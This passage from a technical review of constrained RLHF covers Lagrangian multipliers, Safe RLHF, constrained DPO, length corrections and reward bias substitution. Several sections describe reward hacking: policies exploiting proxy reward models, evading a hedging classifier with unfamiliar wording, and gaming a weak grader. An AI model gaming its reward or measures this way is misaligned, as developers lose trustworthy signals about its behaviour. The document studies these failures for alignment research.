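Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reimplemented ξ-PPO as a baseline for their method, BSPO. They trained Alpaca-7B on the scores of proxy reward models with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, and used an 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The reimplementation again maximized closeness to the starting model, with one constraint that held the proxy score at the most cautious proxy point from several PPO runs.

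They found that tanh slowed the multiplier's changes too much. Their batches were large, so a run had few updates, and the multiplier stayed high for too long after the score reached its target. They replaced tanh with clipping between −1 and 1. Clipping seems the better default for a signed multiplier because it doesn't slow its changes within the bounds and lets it leave a bound as soon as the error changes sign.

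The constraint kept the proxy score near its target, but the gold score kept changing, and Dai and colleagues conclude that a proxy score alone may not be enough to set a threshold for overoptimization. The changing gold score also suggests that training had not settled. In theory, only one policy reaches a given average proxy score while staying as close as possible to the starting model, so the gold score should stop changing once training finds that policy. Dai and colleagues attribute instability to the Lagrangian approach itself, and report that response length was least stable under constrained PPO, varying unpredictably during training.

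BSPO had a higher win rate against the starting model than constrained PPO and the four other baselines. The paper's discussion does not rank those five against each other. This comparison tests whether a method improves answers, but constrained PPO did succeed at the narrower task of holding a learned score at its target.

### Harmfulness as a constraint

Developers want less harmfulness than the reference policy produces, so it is not a nuisance attribute. The mechanism is still the same, and *Safe RLHF* tested it with human evaluators.

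A team at Peking University asked crowdworkers to rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers also labeled each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The team then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

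The labels give the cost model a meaningful zero because the team's loss function also pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. A model trained only on comparisons learns how answers to the same prompt differ. Adding 5 to every answer's score on one prompt would not change its predictions, so a limit of zero would be arbitrary. A developer who wants to hold friendliness steady with an ordinary reward model has this problem. Subtracting the reference policy's mean score on the same prompt, as suggested for length, would remove the arbitrary offset.

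The team updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln m\leftarrow \ln m+\eta\, m\,\big(J_C-d\big)$$

The extra factor of $m$ makes large multipliers change much faster than small ones. With the team's later step size of 0.04, if the average cost stays 3 units above the limit, the multiplier rises from 1 to more than 100 in ten updates. An ordinary additive update would raise it to 2.2. If the cost instead stays 3 units below the limit, the multiplier falls only to 0.44. This asymmetry may suit a limit on harm, but it would be a defect when holding an attribute at a target.

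The team ran three rounds of training, with new comparisons and new reward and cost models for each. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Human evaluators judged 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. The final model's Elo rating, a score based on pairwise comparisons, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the gaps were 245 and 268 points. These improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because the team also added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from earlier versions.

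The third round is the most relevant to nuisance attributes. The model was already safe enough by then, and the team reports that training mostly preserved its harmlessness while helpfulness rose.

### The comparison with fixed weights

The team also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less and weights of 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but the learned multiplier did better.

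With a KL term, a learned multiplier can't beat the best fixed weight at the optimum, so its advantage must come from the path that training takes, from the sweep missing a good fixed weight, or from some other difference between the runs.

The KL penalty is one such difference. *Safe RLHF* splits the KL penalty between reward and cost and divides the combined objective by $1+m$, which works out as

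$$\frac{r-m\,c}{1+m}-\frac{\beta}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Multiplying by $1+m$ shows that this is equivalent to maximizing $r-mc$ with a KL weight of $\beta(1+m)/2$. With the team's $\beta$ of 0.1, the KL weight is 0.1 when the multiplier is 1 and 0.55 when it is 10. The team's formula for the fixed-weight reward doesn't divide by $1+m$. If those runs kept a KL weight of 0.1, the ones with large cost weights had a much weaker pull toward the reference policy than dividing would have given them. That could explain some of their poor results, though probably less at weights of 1 and 2, where the KL weights differ little.

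### What later methods change

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that also take images. Most other successors keep the limit on average harmfulness and try to make training more efficient or the guarantee stronger. Optimistic primal-dual training changes the multiplier update, while Zhang and colleagues solve the policy problem before each multiplier update. L3Ms replace the multiplier with a barrier, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces it with a fixed penalty on violations.

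Several methods build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without sampling new ones during training. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) start with a multiplier $m$, relabel the answer with the higher $r-mc$ in each pair as the better one, and run DPO on the new labels. They then measure the trained policy's average cost, adjust the multiplier and repeat. The table gives average scores on 2,000 test prompts, with a cost limit of 0.

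| Model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, $m=1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, $m=0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Constrained DPO with a multiplier of 0.4 came much closer to the limit than the first Safe RLHF model, which was far safer than required and earned less reward. The Safe RLHF model started from Alpaca-7B and the others from Llama 2, so the gap in reward cannot be attributed to the methods alone.

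Costs still varied widely between answers. The reported spread around the average of −0.58 is 16.7, so if costs are roughly normal, nearly half the answers exceed the limit. HC-RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes briefly, addresses uncertainty in the average instead. It requires high confidence that the model meets the limit, whereas an ordinary constraint just uses the measured average. Liu and colleagues scored five answers per prompt, so the margin needed depends on how similar answers to the same prompt are. If 16.7 is a standard deviation, 95% confidence would require a measured average at least 0.27 to 0.61 below the limit, so an average of −0.58 might fail. A developer could require similar confidence that an attribute lies within a band around its target, but would need more samples or a wider band.

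*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* needs two trained models instead of three. It first trains one model for helpfulness with DPO, then trains a second on harmlessness comparisons, using the change in the first model's probabilities as the reward. Most of the experiments fix the multiplier at a value from 1 to 4. An adaptive version started from the model trained at 2, used an existing cost model to update the multiplier, and improved results significantly in less than an hour of extra training. This looks practical, although the extra training may account for some of the improvement. The final Safe RLHF model still did better on Safe RLHF's own test prompts but worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

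The same paper describes two methods that don't learn a multiplier. SACPO also trains in two stages but requires the right multiplier in advance. SafeDPO swaps the labels of any pair in which the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, then runs DPO. Neither method has a way to correct an attribute that misses its target.

### When the policy changes the scorer's errors

None of these experiments holds sentiment, readability, hedging or sycophancy at a two-sided target. The closest work includes the proposed upper limit on agreement with the user and Dierking and colleagues' fixed penalty on the mix of perspectives. Signed multipliers could apply to all of these attributes, but the classifier would have to stay accurate as the policy changes.

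Suppose a developer wants to keep the share of answers that hedge at 20%. The classifier detects 90% of hedged answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so the measured rate is 22%, which the developer sets as the target. During training, the reward favors hedging and the multiplier penalizes hedges that the classifier detects. The policy can raise its reward without raising the penalty by hedging in less familiar words. If the classifier then detects only 70% of hedged answers, the measured rate is still 22% when the true rate has risen to 26%, so the multiplier does not correct the increase.

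Dai and colleagues measured a similar loss of accuracy in reward models. They flagged responses containing a token that would be very unlikely in the reward model's training data. In three PPO runs, the proxy reward model's preferences matched the gold model's in 72% to 76% of comparisons involving unflagged responses, but in only 58% to 62% of comparisons involving flagged responses. The share of flagged responses grew during training. BSPO penalizes such tokens, and a similar penalty might keep a policy within the range where an attribute classifier is accurate.

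Another remedy is to keep the classifier out of the multiplier update. In the theoretical version of *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, people label the current policy's answers as safe or unsafe, and those labels are used to update the multiplier. The experiments use a cost model instead because fresh labels are expensive. But the multiplier update requires only an average over responses, which a modest number of labels can estimate. In the hedging example, 400 labeled answers would estimate a rate of 20% with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The classifier could still score every response for the policy update, while occasional batches of human labels corrected the target as the classifier's errors changed.

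## What else changes when one attribute is held

A multiplier on length changes how much the combined score favors long answers, but it does not correct the reward model's other flaws. If the reward model also overrates confident wording, training still makes answers more confident, and holding length at its target can make that increase larger or smaller.

### Why other attributes move

In the 200-token example, suppose the reward favors confident wording as well as length. For normally distributed attributes and a reward that is linear in them, KL-regularized training shifts the attributes' means by

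$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\,w$$

where $\Sigma$ is the attributes' covariance matrix under the reference policy and $w$ lists how much one more unit of each attribute adds to the combined score. Suppose the reward would raise length and confidence by one standard deviation each if they were unrelated. In the reference policy, however, confident answers tend to be shorter because they contain fewer hedges, and the correlation is −0.5.

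| Constraint | Mean length | Multiplier per token | Rise in confidence, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Target of 200 | 200 | 0.001 | 0.75 |
| Target of 150 | 150 | 0.003 | 1.25 |

Without a constraint, the pressure toward longer answers partly offsets the pressure toward confident ones. A length target of 200 weakens the pressure toward longer answers, so confidence rises further. A target of 150 creates pressure toward shorter answers instead, which adds to the pressure toward confident ones.

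With a correlation of +0.5, the target of 200 would instead cut the rise in confidence from 1.5 standard deviations to 0.75. A developer can estimate such correlations from the reference policy's samples before training.

An adaptive KL weight can add to the drift. In the example with a correlation of −0.5, holding length at 200 lowers the KL divergence from 0.5 to 0.375 nats. A controller that keeps the divergence at 0.5 would lower $\beta$ to bring it back up. This would let other attributes move further, and confidence would rise by 0.87 standard deviations instead of 0.75.

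### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for cases where correcting one bias of a reward changes another without improving the answers. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on chat prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted a fixed penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and ran four seeds at each value.

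| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy, open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers dropped when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

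The penalty targeted only length, but at its highest value the model also stated more confidence and got more open-ended questions wrong. Multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy (the last row) did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left accuracy and calibration almost unchanged, so the penalty made them worse.

Lamparth and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score hedged answers below confident ones, so the penalty and the reward both favor dropping hedges. They did not measure whether confidence came to matter more to the reward during training. The change also seems to come more from lost accuracy than from added confidence. Between no penalty and a penalty of 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, and 0.15 of that came from lower accuracy. The 95% interval for the lower accuracy runs from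 0.29 to 0.52, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The experiment covers only one model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

One of the tested mitigations was a fixed penalty, and the others corrected the reward model's scores. None was a constraint with a learned multiplier. The mechanism should still apply to learned multipliers, because with a KL term, a multiplier that has settled gives the same policy as a fixed penalty of the same size.

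The penalty would probably differ, though. By interpolation, holding length at the original 192 tokens would have required a penalty of about 3, and even at a penalty of 4 the signs of overconfidence were only borderline statistically significant. Clear harm appeared at 170 tokens, 11% below the starting length. The result is therefore stronger evidence of risk from token budgets than from holding length at its starting value.

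### Side effects that benchmarks miss

Benchmarks for reward models use a fixed set of responses, which the trained policy may never produce. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such scores cannot be used to determine whether a correction worked. In their construction, only the correlations in the reference policy change, while the reward model, the correction and every benchmark score stay the same. Depending on these correlations, the correction improves the answers without side effects, improves them with side effects, replaces one bias with another, or only makes the answers worse.

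They also tested two published length corrections on five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 responses to a prompt. One correction, by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across all the chat prompts together, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. For one reward model, the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so the model tended to give shorter answers higher scores. GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt, so a developer using it should check the correlation among those responses.

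The other correction, from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), removes a direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long responses from short ones. It brought the same-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models. For four of the models, the responses chosen after correction won more than half of length-controlled comparisons with the uncorrected model's choices, but for the fifth they won 46.2%. Three researchers worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

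Fein and colleagues also found biases toward length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five strong reward models, and some of these biases were hard to correct this way. A policy trained against such a model can therefore exploit other flaws when length is fixed.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published mitigations, none of which came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness on the trained policy's own responses, and repeating the test with a second reference policy. Part of this takes little extra work during constrained training, because each step already samples responses and a developer can log other attributes without constraining them.

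### Meeting the measure without keeping the property

A policy can also hold the measured attribute at its target while the property the developer cares about changes. Very different answers can have the same token count, just as they can receive the same score from the rewards that Wang and colleagues describe. A 200-token answer may explain one point with an example or list six points in clipped phrases and abbreviations. If the reward favors more content, the policy can write more densely at the same length, which makes the answer harder to read.

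A length penalty can reduce tokens and characters by different amounts. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a Gemma reward model picked the best of eight responses. Adding a length penalty to it reduced the tokens in the chosen responses by 12% but the characters by only 6%. The paper's Qwen model showed no such difference, so this may be chance.

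When a classifier measures the attribute, a policy has more ways to meet the target without holding the attribute itself, as in the earlier example of hedges that a classifier misses. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which a weak language model graded answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that a stronger panel of judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. That grader supplied the reward, but a classifier in a constraint could fail in the same way.

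With a multiplier of $m$, the policy gains $m$ in reward for every unit by which it lowers the measured cost, whether or not the underlying property changes. A multiplier near zero therefore gives the policy almost no incentive to game the measure. When the multiplier is large, it is worth checking the property with a second measure not used in training, such as character count for length or human labels for politeness. If the two measures agreed under the reference policy but no longer do, the policy is probably exploiting a difference between them.

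### Missing the target on new prompts

Failure to generalize is a different problem, in which the measure is accurate and the average is on target for the training prompts but off target for others. This happened in the token-budget experiments when response caps or harder questions made answers longer at evaluation. Training on a wider range of prompts might have helped, but changing the measure would not have.

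In a favorable case, a constraint enforced during training can also hold on new prompts. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) trains a policy to maximize a safety score while requiring a minimum average helpfulness score. Before training, the policy fell short of the minimum by 0.239. Afterwards, the shortfall was 0.0006 on 74,000 training examples and zero on 7,000 test examples. But the policy had only two candidate answers per prompt, and a model that writes its own answers has many more ways to behave differently on new prompts.

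A change in the mix of prompts can make a policy miss its target even if the policy itself hasn't changed. Suppose the reference policy writes 100 tokens in casual chat and 300 on technical questions, and training uses equal numbers of each. If 80% of users' prompts are casual, the reference policy averages 140 tokens instead of 200. A fair test compares the trained policy with the reference policy on the same new prompts.

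### Removing length from the reward

A developer can try to remove length's influence from the reward instead of constraining the policy. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two outputs whose sum predicts human preferences. Training pushes the first output to correlate with length and the second not to, and RL uses only the second.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the remaining output had a correlation of −0.03 with length and predicted preferences with 69.2% accuracy, against 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. It was still much more accurate when people had preferred the longer response (82.4%) than when they had preferred the shorter one (45.4%), though the gap was smaller than the ordinary model's (86.8% and 39.3%). At equal lengths, policies trained with ODIN usually scored higher than policies trained with a tuned length penalty. A later test by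 Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues review, found that ODIN had no advantage over an uncorrected reward, although ODIN's answers were 21% shorter.

Chen and colleagues also give an argument for learned multipliers. They note that the penalty needed to cancel the reward's dependence on length can keep changing during RL because the policy's responses change, but they used a constant and tuned it by hand.

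Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a fixed penalty per token to DPO. In their dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long. With the penalty, answers stayed much closer to the starting model's length but still grew slightly. Penalized runs with a KL weight of 0.05 produced answers as long as those from ordinary runs with a weight of 0.5, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The benefit is less clear when the KL weight is the same. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that, at a weight of 0.05, both penalties lowered the win rate on summaries from about 56% to 45%. They consider this drop significant, while Park and colleagues do not.

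Zhao and colleagues question the assumption that reward rises linearly with length. They train an ordinary reward model and then a small network that predicts its score from length alone. They then retrain the reward model to predict preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions, alternating between the two models every eight steps. The fitted curve of reward against length rises steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattens.

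The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns show the reward model's accuracy when people preferred the longer response and when they preferred the shorter one. The other columns describe a policy trained by DPO on the reward model's labels.

| Reward model | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred | Length-controlled win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
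| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |

Bias fitting came closest to equal accuracy, and its policy had the highest win rate and the shortest answers. Overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.8%. These tests used DPO and best-of-eight selection, which optimize the reward less strongly than a long RL run does. Lamparth and colleagues report that the method also raised length-controlled win rates under GRPO.

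### Using a corrected reward with a constraint

None of these corrections holds length at a target. Even if a correction removed the reward per token in the example with confident wording, the pressure for confidence would still shorten answers to 175 tokens and raise confidence by one standard deviation. The loss function can also change length, as GRPO's division by response length does. A length constraint corrects such drift whatever its cause, but it does not change the reward's preference for confident wording.

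Correcting the reward as well as holding mean length adds nothing in the simple case where the reward's flaw is a constant amount per token. Every policy with a mean of 200 tokens gains the same total from that flaw, so removing it doesn't change which of these policies is best. In the example, it only moves the multiplier from 0.001 to −0.001.

The correction becomes useful when the reward's length bias follows a curve like the one Zhao and colleagues found. If reward rises steeply up to 100 tokens and then levels off, a policy can gain reward by lengthening its shortest answers and trimming its longest ones, without changing the mean length. A constraint on the mean does not prevent this, but subtracting the curve from the reward removes the incentive. A correction would also help if the reward favored length on some kinds of prompts and brevity on others. It would be sensible to correct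 the reward first, check it on responses to the same prompt, and then use a signed multiplier to control the remaining drift. None of these papers tests the combination.

### When better answers need more words

Length should sometimes affect the reward, although all this assumes it should not. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer longer answers because they explain more, and that some users ask for detail. In results cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Bu and colleagues found that two corrections for length, including ODIN's, more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the length output and gives it a weight that depends on the prompt. A GPT-4o judge preferred answers from the model trained with this method 37% of the time and answers from the model trained on an uncorrected reward 28% of the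 time, but this was a single run.

For reasoning, *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) gives a simple derivation. If accuracy $\mathrm{Acc}(L)$ rises with length $L$, a fixed penalty $\lambda$ per token leads the policy to maximize $\mathrm{Acc}(L)-\lambda L$. The best length satisfies

$$\mathrm{Acc}'(L)=\lambda$$

so the model stops reasoning while extra tokens would still improve accuracy. A length constraint has the same cost if its target is below the length at which accuracy levels off, and the multiplier then settles at the accuracy lost per token. With a learned reward, though, the multiplier cannot show whether that loss is real. A multiplier of 0.002 could mean that each token improves the answer or that the reward model merely likes long answers. To find out, a developer could train at two targets and have people compare the answers.

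*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model could drop 90% of its reasoning on grade-school problems and still answer correctly, but that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs. It therefore penalizes length less on hard questions. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) likewise attributes part of the accuracy loss from simple length penalties to a mismatch with question difficulty.

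*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation for the accuracy loss. It used the simplest length limit, cutting off long answers, and improved the RL algorithm, for example by normalizing rewards over the whole batch. Length fell by more than 70%, and accuracy was higher than with any earlier method in the comparison. Some of the accuracy loss reported elsewhere may therefore come from poor training rather than from the limit itself. But reasoning models produce many unnecessary tokens before this training, so the result is weak evidence about chat answers that are already short.

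### Several constraints at once

If holding one attribute makes another drift, the obvious fix is to constrain the second one too. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version of GRPO in which each constraint has its own multiplier, which is updated using only that constraint's error. Li and colleagues' optimistic method also gives each constrained score its own multiplier, then adds the weighted scores into one reward.

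The multipliers still affect each other through the policy. In the example, holding length alone requires a multiplier of 0.001. Holding confidence at its original level as well raises the length multiplier to 0.002, because the pressure for confident wording no longer helps to keep answers short. Adding a constraint partway through a run is therefore likely to move the existing multipliers and make their attributes miss their targets for a while.

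*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* gives the exact relation. Near the optimum, a small change in the multipliers changes the attributes' means in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(c_1,\dots,c_K)\big]$$

where the covariance is between the constrained attributes of responses to the same prompt. Correlated attributes therefore slow the multipliers down. Take two attributes with equal variance, equal dual step sizes and a policy that reaches its optimum between updates. With small steps and a correlation of 0.5, errors in one combination of the attributes take about 3 times as long to disappear as errors in another. At a correlation of 0.9, they take 19 times as long. Multiplying the errors by the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix would remove the difference, although the estimate becomes unreliable when attributes are nearly identical.

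Targets for nearly identical attributes can also conflict. If a model writes 4.3 characters per token, 200 tokens come to about 860 characters. If a developer asks for 200 tokens and 1,000 characters, the policy can hardly meet both targets without using longer words, and the two multipliers will grow in opposite directions until it does. Targets taken from the reference policy avoid such conflicts. But every added constraint can rule out changes that would improve the answers, so a developer may do better to constrain a few attributes, log the others and add a constraint on one of those only if it drifts.
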